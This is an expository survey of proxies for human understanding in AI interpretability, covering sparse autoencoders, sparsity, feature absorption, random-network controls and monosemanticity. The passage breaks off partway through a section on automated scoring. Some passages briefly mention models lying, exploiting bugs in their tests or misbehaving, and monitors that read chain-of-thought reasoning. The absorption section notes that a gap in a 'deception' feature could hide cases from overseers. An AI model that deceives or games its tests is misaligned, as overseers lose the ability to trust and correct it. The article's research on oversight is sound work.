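# Measurable stand-ins for human understanding in AI alignment: sparsity, monosemanticity, description length, simulatability and chain-of-thought faithfulness

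## Understanding and its measurable stand-ins

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Many of its methods require a person to understand a component inside a neural network, an explanation of why the network gave an answer, or the reasoning that a language model writes down before it acts. A stand-in is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the judgement "a human can understand this". The five in common use are sparsity, monosemanticity, description length, simulatability, and the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning.

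Researchers use stand-ins mostly for practical reasons, because asking people is slow and expensive. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) tried to do without one by making people part of the optimisation. They trained 500 decision trees (flow charts of simple questions that end in a prediction) on each of several small datasets, then searched for an accurate tree that people could also work through quickly. To score a single tree, they gave a group of machine learning researchers an eight-question quiz about it, and the search ran for ten rounds. In an earlier pilot, online crowd workers varied so much that the search stopped being cost-effective. Ten human measurements are enough to find a decent decision tree, but training a large neural network takes many thousands of steps, each with its own score.

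Human ratings are also hard to train on directly because they are not differentiable. Training usually works by calculating how a tiny change in each of the network's weights, its internal settings, would change the score, and that can't be calculated from a person's rating. Researchers can get round this by fitting a statistical model that predicts the ratings, as Lage and colleagues did for the trees nobody had yet tested, but the prediction is then a stand-in too. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that automatic measures of interpretability are often non-differentiable as well, so speed and cost seem to be the stronger reasons for using stand-ins.

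Explanations of AI systems are rarely tested on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and identified only 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because their search picked up a human study only if the title or abstract mentioned it in certain phrases, and an earlier survey of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues found user tests in about one in five. Meanwhile, automatic measures have multiplied. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected such measures from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 categories.

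### Neurons, features and written reasoning

A neural network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A neuron is a single unit in that arithmetic, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the activations change with every token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard for a person to understand a network one neuron at a time. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

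Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that they treat as one unit of meaning. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the basic design. An encoder takes the list of activations x and calculates a strength fᵢ(x) for every feature i in a large dictionary. On any one input most of these strengths are zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

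x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. Training brings it closer to the original x, while a penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The dictionary normally has more entries than the network has neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on 4,096 features they extracted from a layer of 512 neurons.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of that time, by training a dictionary of about 34 million features on its middle layer. One feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, few enough for a patient person to read through. But the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, so someone who understood every feature could still be missing up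 to 35% of it.

SAEs are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool. But the case for preferring them to neurons has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. It is in ordinary language, so people can read it without special tools. A monitor is a person, or more often another AI model, that reads the chain of thought (or the model's actions or activations) and flags anything suspicious. The difficulty is that the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

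### Three things "understanding" can mean

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas and rarely said which one they meant. For alignment, it helps to separate three possible meanings of "a human can understand this."

- **A person can state what a part does.** Someone looks at a feature, says "this fires on the Golden Gate Bridge", and turns out to be right on text they haven't seen.
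- **A person can predict the model.** Given a new input, they can say what the model will output.
- **An overseer catches a fault.** A person or an automated monitor notices that the model is lying, say, or exploiting a bug in its tests, and can explain or correct it.

Stating and predicting are both forms of comprehension. Catching a fault is oversight success, and it is what most alignment methods are finally for.

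None of the three guarantees the others. A person could correctly label all 300 features active on a token and still not know which word the model will produce next, because that depends on how the features combine. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may predict its behaviour fairly well while knowing nothing about its parts. Being able to predict a model's ordinary behaviour may not help a person oversee it if the fault appears only on unusual inputs. So a study showing that people can label features does not show that they can supervise the model. The later sections therefore sort the experimental evidence by which of the three each study measured.

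### How directly a test involves people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of interpretability into three grades, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

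A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They can also be asked to predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, which is called forward simulation, or to say what change to the input would change the output, which is called counterfactual simulation.

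In a functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, and shows that a method scores well on it, without testing people. All five stand-ins can be used in this kind of evaluation, and most current work on SAEs relies on it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the SAEBench benchmark measures SAE quality with six proxy metrics.

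Language models have made the last two grades harder to tell apart. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the automated interpretability score, for which a language model reads examples of text that activate a feature, writes a short description of the feature, and then predicts which new passages will activate it. The procedure is almost identical to a human-grounded test, except that a language model takes the place of the person. The score therefore belongs with the functional measures until someone shows that language models and people succeed and fail on the same features.

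Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional measures were most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated. They also accepted them for methods still at an early stage and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A test on people can still measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to the model's actual reasoning.

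Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If the raters already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation, and if they don't know, they can only report whether it sounds right. This seems correct about ratings, but it doesn't rule out experiments on the model itself. For example, a researcher can delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

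They use an invented example to extend the warning to tests of how well people perform. Suppose a system explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted commas look absurd and make people suspicious. Yet the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached any answer.

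The example is relevant to oversight success as well as faithfulness. The explanations do help its users catch more errors, but only as long as wrong answers come with silly-looking highlights, and nobody relying on the explanations would know when that stopped being true. A good result on an oversight test is therefore more trustworthy when there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

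Full faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and critics can always find such a case. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers instead measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

### What a justified stand-in needs

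What would entitle someone to use a number in place of a person's understanding? At least three things.

The first requirement is an argument that the quantity causes understanding or reliably accompanies it. For sparsity, the argument is roughly that people can hold only a few things in mind, so an activation made of a few parts is easier to follow than one made of thousands. Such arguments are easy to make and can be wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

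A correlation with tests on people comes next. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one and relied partly on reading the features themselves. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries that did well on the training objective also tended to contain interpretable features, but they still called the objective "only a proxy for what we actually care about". Some measures may not even reliably distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared metrics for SAEs trained on image models, and only the two they had designed themselves, which use concepts labelled by humans, could do so.

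A correlation found on one task may not carry over to another. In the study by Lage and colleagues, the search guided by human response times ended at trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths when the task was to identify poisonous mushrooms, but at trees that used the fewest input variables when the task was to predict income from census data. The study was small and measured speed, but it suggests that no single formula defines "simple for a person", even for decision trees. In simulations on the same datasets, the researchers also found that the right measure, taken on a handful of inputs, could work better than the wrong measure calculated exactly, which is a reason to run a few human tests where practical.

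The last requirement is that the measure still correlates with understanding after people optimise for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. Among models that nobody has selected or trained for a high score, those with high scores may usually be easier to understand. But training for the score favours any change that raises it, including changes that don't help a person understand the model.

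SAE training shows how a stand-in can improve while the thing it stands for stays the same. The usual penalty adds up the strengths of the active features, on the assumption that a low total means few active features. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction in the dictionary halves the penalty, but the reconstruction and the set of active features don't change. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction before adding up. They could do so because the loophole is visible in the algebra. Finding a loophole in the link between sparsity and human understanding requires checking with people again after training, because the algebra would not show it.

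Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice looks incomplete here. They suggest validating a measure on people and then treating the rest as an optimisation problem. This meets the second requirement but not the third, because the optimisation may produce models unlike any that those people saw.

How much this matters depends on what a stand-in is used for. For each of the five stand-ins, the table lists what researchers measure it on and where they use it.

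| Stand-in | What researchers measure it on | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Activations, sometimes weights | Training SAEs; training networks in which most weights are zero |
| Monosemanticity | The activations of one neuron or feature, often with a short description of it | Scoring SAE features after training |
| Description length | Weights, or activations together with the dictionary that encodes them | Comparing SAEs and choosing the size of a dictionary |
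| Simulatability | Explanations, together with the model's outputs | Comparing methods of explanation |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | The text a model writes as reasoning | Deciding how far to trust a monitor that reads the reasoning |

Researchers optimise sparsity more routinely than the other stand-ins, so Goodhart's law already applies to it. The others serve mainly as checks afterwards, and for that purpose a correlation with human tests might be enough. This division is not stable, however, because a stand-in used as a check can also become a training target. *MonoLoss* (2026) argues that the usual SAE objectives encourage monosemanticity only indirectly, and proposes a training objective that targets it.

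## Sparsity

Something is sparse if most of its parts are zero. A computer can count zeros quickly, and a slightly altered version of the count can be included in a training objective. Researchers apply the word to a neural network's activations, weights and circuits, and a network can be sparse in one of these without being sparse in the others.

### Activations, weights and circuits

Activation sparsity means that most of the numbers a network produces on a given input are zero. The usual measure is L0, the average number of nonzero units per input. An SAE with 30,000 features and an L0 of 50 uses about 50 of them on a typical token, though not the same 50 each time.

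Weight sparsity concerns the network's fixed parameters. If the weight between two units is zero, neither influences the other through that connection on any input.

A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job, such as closing a quotation mark. Researchers draw it as a graph, with units as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and measure its size by counting nodes or edges. Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights produce sparse circuits, as long as the network's own units serve as the features. Sparse activations don't guarantee sparse circuits, because a few active features could still all influence one another.

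### The SAE loss

An SAE's loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In its classic form, averaged over many tokens, it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations x and their reconstruction x̂. This term alone doesn't penalize the SAE for using many features. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, known as L1, times a constant λ chosen by the researcher. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The formula assumes that every feature's direction has length one. Otherwise, each strength has to be multiplied by the length of its feature's direction to close the loophole described earlier.

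The penalty uses L1 because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves L0, the number of active features, unchanged, so L0 gives no direction for adjusting the weight during training. L1 changes smoothly, so it serves as a stand-in for L0, which is itself a stand-in for understanding. However, L1 also distorts feature strengths. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength s. The SAE picks the strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is f = s − λ/2. It therefore underestimates each strength by λ/2 and drops features weaker than that altogether.

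Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

### Two arguments for sparsity

Why should any of this help a person understand a model? Spelled out in full, the earlier argument about human memory goes:

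1. People can keep only a few items in mind at once.
2. To follow a computation, a person has to keep its active parts in mind together.
3. A sparser representation has fewer active parts on each input.
4. So a sparser representation is easier for a person to follow.

The argument leaves out the work of learning what the parts mean. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation the model ever produces would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but nobody could learn its billions of entries. L0 doesn't measure the size of the dictionary, which is why some researchers count bits instead. The argument also doesn't apply directly to typical SAEs, because 300 features may be active on one token and nobody can keep that many in mind at once. A defender could reply that only a few of the 300 matter to any particular question. That seems right, but then the relevant number is the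 size of the circuit, and L0 matters much less.

The other argument is about recovering the features that the model really uses:

1. A model represents the world with features, each of them a direction in its activations, and it has more features than neurons. (This is the superposition hypothesis.)
2. Only a few features are active on any input, because most things in the world are absent from most situations.
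3. When data arise in this way, a dictionary that reconstructs them well with few active entries will match the features that produced them.
4. So a well-trained SAE finds the model's own features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Heap and colleagues also point out that the second premise may depend on the subject. A word like "serendipitous" is rare in text, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in chess games.

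The recovery argument does not depend on any facts about human minds, so a reader with unlimited memory would have just as much reason to accept it. If it succeeds, it gives us the model's features, but concluding that people can understand them requires a further premise, that the model divides the world into roughly the same categories as people do.

The two arguments also imply different values of L0. Lower is always better if the concern is memory, but if the concern is recovery, the correct L0 is the number of features the model actually has active, and going below it is a mistake.

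### Models trained to be sparse

The best evidence for the memory argument comes from models trained to be sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in a thousand. They also limited activations, but less severely, to about one in four non-zero.

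They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, deleting nodes by freezing them at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

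Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", so they also analyzed three circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the type of mark to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

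I count that as real comprehension, since the researchers predicted the model's behaviour on inputs they had not yet tried. But they had built the model, spent a day on the circuit, and picked these three circuits because they looked simple. A test on outside participants would be stronger evidence.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked beyond the three circuits and examined non-zero weights one at a time. They deleted a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on fresh text. Under their strictest criterion, 15% of the sampled weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable rule. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same architecture and 0.4%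 in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training greatly increased the share of weights with a reliable rule, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had none.

A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Predicting "he" or "she" correctly, which the model had actually learned to do, took about 10 nodes. So the search can produce some of what a circuit appears to reveal about the model.

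In another test, Drori ran the search many times on sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed on sentences about two people of the same gender, which the full model completed correctly 81% of the time. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Early on, Drori chose to set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but later suspected that using the averages would have given more faithful circuits. This fits Goodhart's law, since choosing the method that gave smaller circuits may have made them less faithful.

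Sparse models also take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs need 100 to 1,000 times more than dense models of comparable ability, and they don't expect models like theirs to reach the frontier. Their value for overseeing frontier models therefore depends on how much a sparse model reveals about a dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it makes attention sparse in a model that is already trained. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones more than chance would predict, but only partly. This is a problem only if people study the sparse version but keep using the dense one, since the two models work somewhat differently.

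Activation sparsity can also be built into a model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active on a token. On an automated interpretability test of 100 randomly chosen neurons, where guessing scores 0.5, the sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model with equal loss scored 0.605, and one with as many neurons as the sparse model scored 0.667, so width explains little of the gain. The stories' mostly simple, concrete ideas probably make neurons easier to describe, but the dense models were trained on the same stories.

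### Sparse codes and true features

The Sparse Transformer also allows an unusually fair test of the recovery argument, because its data are known to be sparse. The output of each feed-forward layer is by construction a sum of 8 vectors from a known set of 8,192. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE on one layer's output with the correct dictionary size and L0. They then compared each true vector with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.465. A transcoder, a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The recovery argument seems to fail at its third premise, at least for SAEs as people currently train them.

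Results on artificial data agree, with one important exception. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with matching settings. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth design, plain TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found only 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Sparse coding can therefore recover the true features, but a good reconstruction at the right L0 is not evidence that it has done so.

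Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, and a wrong value can keep an SAE from learning the true features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a blend of true features.

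Blending features reduces reconstruction error because the features are correlated. If "Canada" usually comes with "North America" and the SAE has room for only one of them, a direction that mixes the two reconstructs the activations better on average than either alone. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with blended features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing exactly the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary on that basis.

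Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the best L0 for real models indirectly. A blended direction overlaps with many unrelated inputs, so they looked for the L0 below which these overlaps increase sharply. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this was around 200. At about that L0, the SAEs were also best at picking out labelled concepts with a few features. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, and the best L0 probably differs from feature to feature. But if 200 is close to right, the two arguments for sparsity conflict in practice, because 200 active features are far too many for a person to keep in mind.

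### Feature absorption

Some features are special cases of others. Every bird is an animal, so whenever a model's "bird" feature is active, its "animal" feature should be too. An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by breaking this rule.

Let the perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b** be a model's directions for "animal" and "bird". The model's activation is **a** for a dog and **a** + **b** for a sparrow. The obvious dictionary, with entries **a** and **b**, represents a sparrow with both features at strength 1.

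Now suppose the bird entry takes over a share δ of the animal direction and becomes **b** + δ**a**. On a sparrow, the animal feature then needs a strength of only 1 − δ:

(1 − δ)**a** + (**b** + δ**a**) = **a** + **b**

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and nothing changes for dogs. The reconstruction error therefore gives the SAE no reason to prefer one δ over another. The penalty does. With each strength multiplied by the length of its direction, the penalty on a sparrow is

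λ[(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)]

This penalty falls steadily from 2λ at δ = 0 to about 1.41λ at δ = 1, so training increases δ. At δ = 1, the animal feature doesn't activate on birds, and L0 on a sparrow has dropped from 2 to 1. The encoder can easily do this by subtracting the evidence for "bird" from the evidence for "animal". The reconstruction was perfect throughout, so the penalty alone caused the animal feature to stop activating on birds.

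Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and produced it deliberately. They trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

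They also found absorption in real language models, using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. One SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B seems to mean "starts with S", and it fires on most words that do, but not on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" fires and carries the information about the first letter. Deleting that feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

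Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, hundreds in all, and was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 or a larger dictionary. An SAE can therefore improve its sparsity score by making its feature labels less accurate. Suppose a feature activates on dogs and horses but not on birds. A person who looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly will label it "animals" and have no sign that birds are missing. A similar gap in a feature for deception could hide the cases an overseer is looking for.

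The information isn't lost, because someone who knew that the bird feature included "animal" could recombine the two. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might help people discover which features are special cases of others. Other researchers are trying to design SAEs around such hierarchies, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the absorption measure as one of its tests.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

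If an SAE reveals what a model has learned, its interpretability scores should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on both versions, and calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 features from each SAE.

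For the larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control where a trained model received a fresh random vector in place of every token, the scores fell close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random networks.

In a comment discussed in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Leo Gao defended SAEs by attributing the result to poor evaluation methods. He expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. Another participant recalled that Bricken and colleagues had tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many features that fire on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and could make little sense of the rest. Single-token features are among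 the easiest for a language model to describe, so a random network can score well with these alone.

Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. The features of random networks fired mostly on one or a few tokens, while those of trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. The two sides therefore largely agree that SAEs find something extra in trained models that the usual scores don't reflect. This is still a problem for human understanding, because a person could label the "span" feature correctly and learn nothing about what training had put into the model.

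Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones at the same L0, so the two kinds could not be distinguished by sparsity.

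The milder version nearly matched full training. It scored 0.79 against full training's 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others. The fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction and editing, scoring about 0.6 on both, while full training reached 0.72 or more on editing. But an SAE with a completely random decoder could equal a trained one at detecting concepts, with a score of 0.70, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

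The near match is weaker evidence against the value of full training than it seems, because the milder version still had plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. The fully frozen SAEs are a better test, and they show that full training adds something, though less than one might expect from the scores for interpretability and concept detection.

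Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should show that it clearly beats the random versions. The audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures in SAEBench, and that most of the others are noisier than the field has assumed.

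## Monosemanticity

The number of active units measures how many parts a person would have to examine, but not whether the person could understand any of them. A neuron or feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

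### Superposition

Why would a network use the same neuron for cats and cars? The superposition hypothesis, the first premise of the recovery argument for sparsity, would explain it: each feature has its own combination of neurons, so different features share neurons. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
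- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, the reading is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their readings both fall to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to label, since the second neuron is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3.

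A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that barely overlap. Bricken and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments on toy models, superposition arose during ordinary training when the useful features were rare in the data. If superposition also arises in large networks, their neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers use SAEs to try to find the right ones.

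Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity, however. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes polysemanticity as something researchers observe and lists three ways it could arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found another when they tried to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

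Sparse activations don't guarantee monosemantic units, as a model with a single on-off neuron shows. Suppose the data contain four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two unrelated situations.

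### Learning a model one unit at a time

The case for monosemanticity as a stand-in is that it would make a huge network learnable in pieces. A hundred units that are each either on or off have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but only a hundred meanings. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Each unit means one thing.
2. A person can learn what each unit means.
3. A unit means the same thing whatever its strength and whichever other units are active.
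4. What the model does follows from adding up the meanings of its active units.
5. So a person can understand the model by learning its units one at a time.

Of these premises, researchers have tried hardest to measure whether each unit has a single meaning, and most of this section covers those measurements. The other premises also need defending.

Nobody could learn every feature in a large dictionary. At one minute per feature, a full-time worker would need about 280 years to learn the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A person could instead look up only the features that are active in a case of interest, using labels written by a language model, but would then depend on those labels being right. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of such labels at only $200 per million features.

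The idea of adding up meanings has some basis in how transformers work. Each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it, so the contributions of different neurons are summed. That doesn't mean their meanings add up too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt found two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. A single vector could also steer the model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength.

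Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that meanings can fail to add up, but not how often this happens among the features a model uses on its own. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude these vectors. That puts the burden of proof on people who assume that meanings add up, which seems fair if they want to rely on that assumption for safety.

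The way units combine may matter more than their labels, even when every label is right, as it did in the sparse model that miscounted brackets in long lists.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift mostly to urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour by current models, so it is not evidence that decomposition fails.

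### Scoring units by hand and by machine

Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons and SAE features on a 14-point rubric. The rater proposed a meaning for each unit, then gave points for confidence in that meaning, how well it fit the activating examples, how well it matched the tokens the unit made more likely, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12.

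A rubric like this covers both when a unit fires and what it does, but it is far too slow for millions of features. The usual alternative is the automated interpretability score, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Their procedure has four steps:

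1. Run the smaller model on a large amount of text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the passages that activate the unit most strongly, along with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. Give a language model only the description and some other passages, and have it predict the unit's activation on every token. This is called simulation.
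4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. If aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²]

A perfect description could score 1, and a useless one should score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

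Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that use less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Disagreement between the two tests can be useful. For example, a description that gives the right word but omits the required context may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

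### Problems with top examples

Most of these scores depend heavily on the passages that activate a unit most strongly. Bills and colleagues used such passages to describe units, then scored the descriptions on a mix of further strongly activating passages and random text. Strongly activating passages are convenient because a typical SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so random text would contain hardly any activity to predict. But they are not typical of the passages on which the unit fires.

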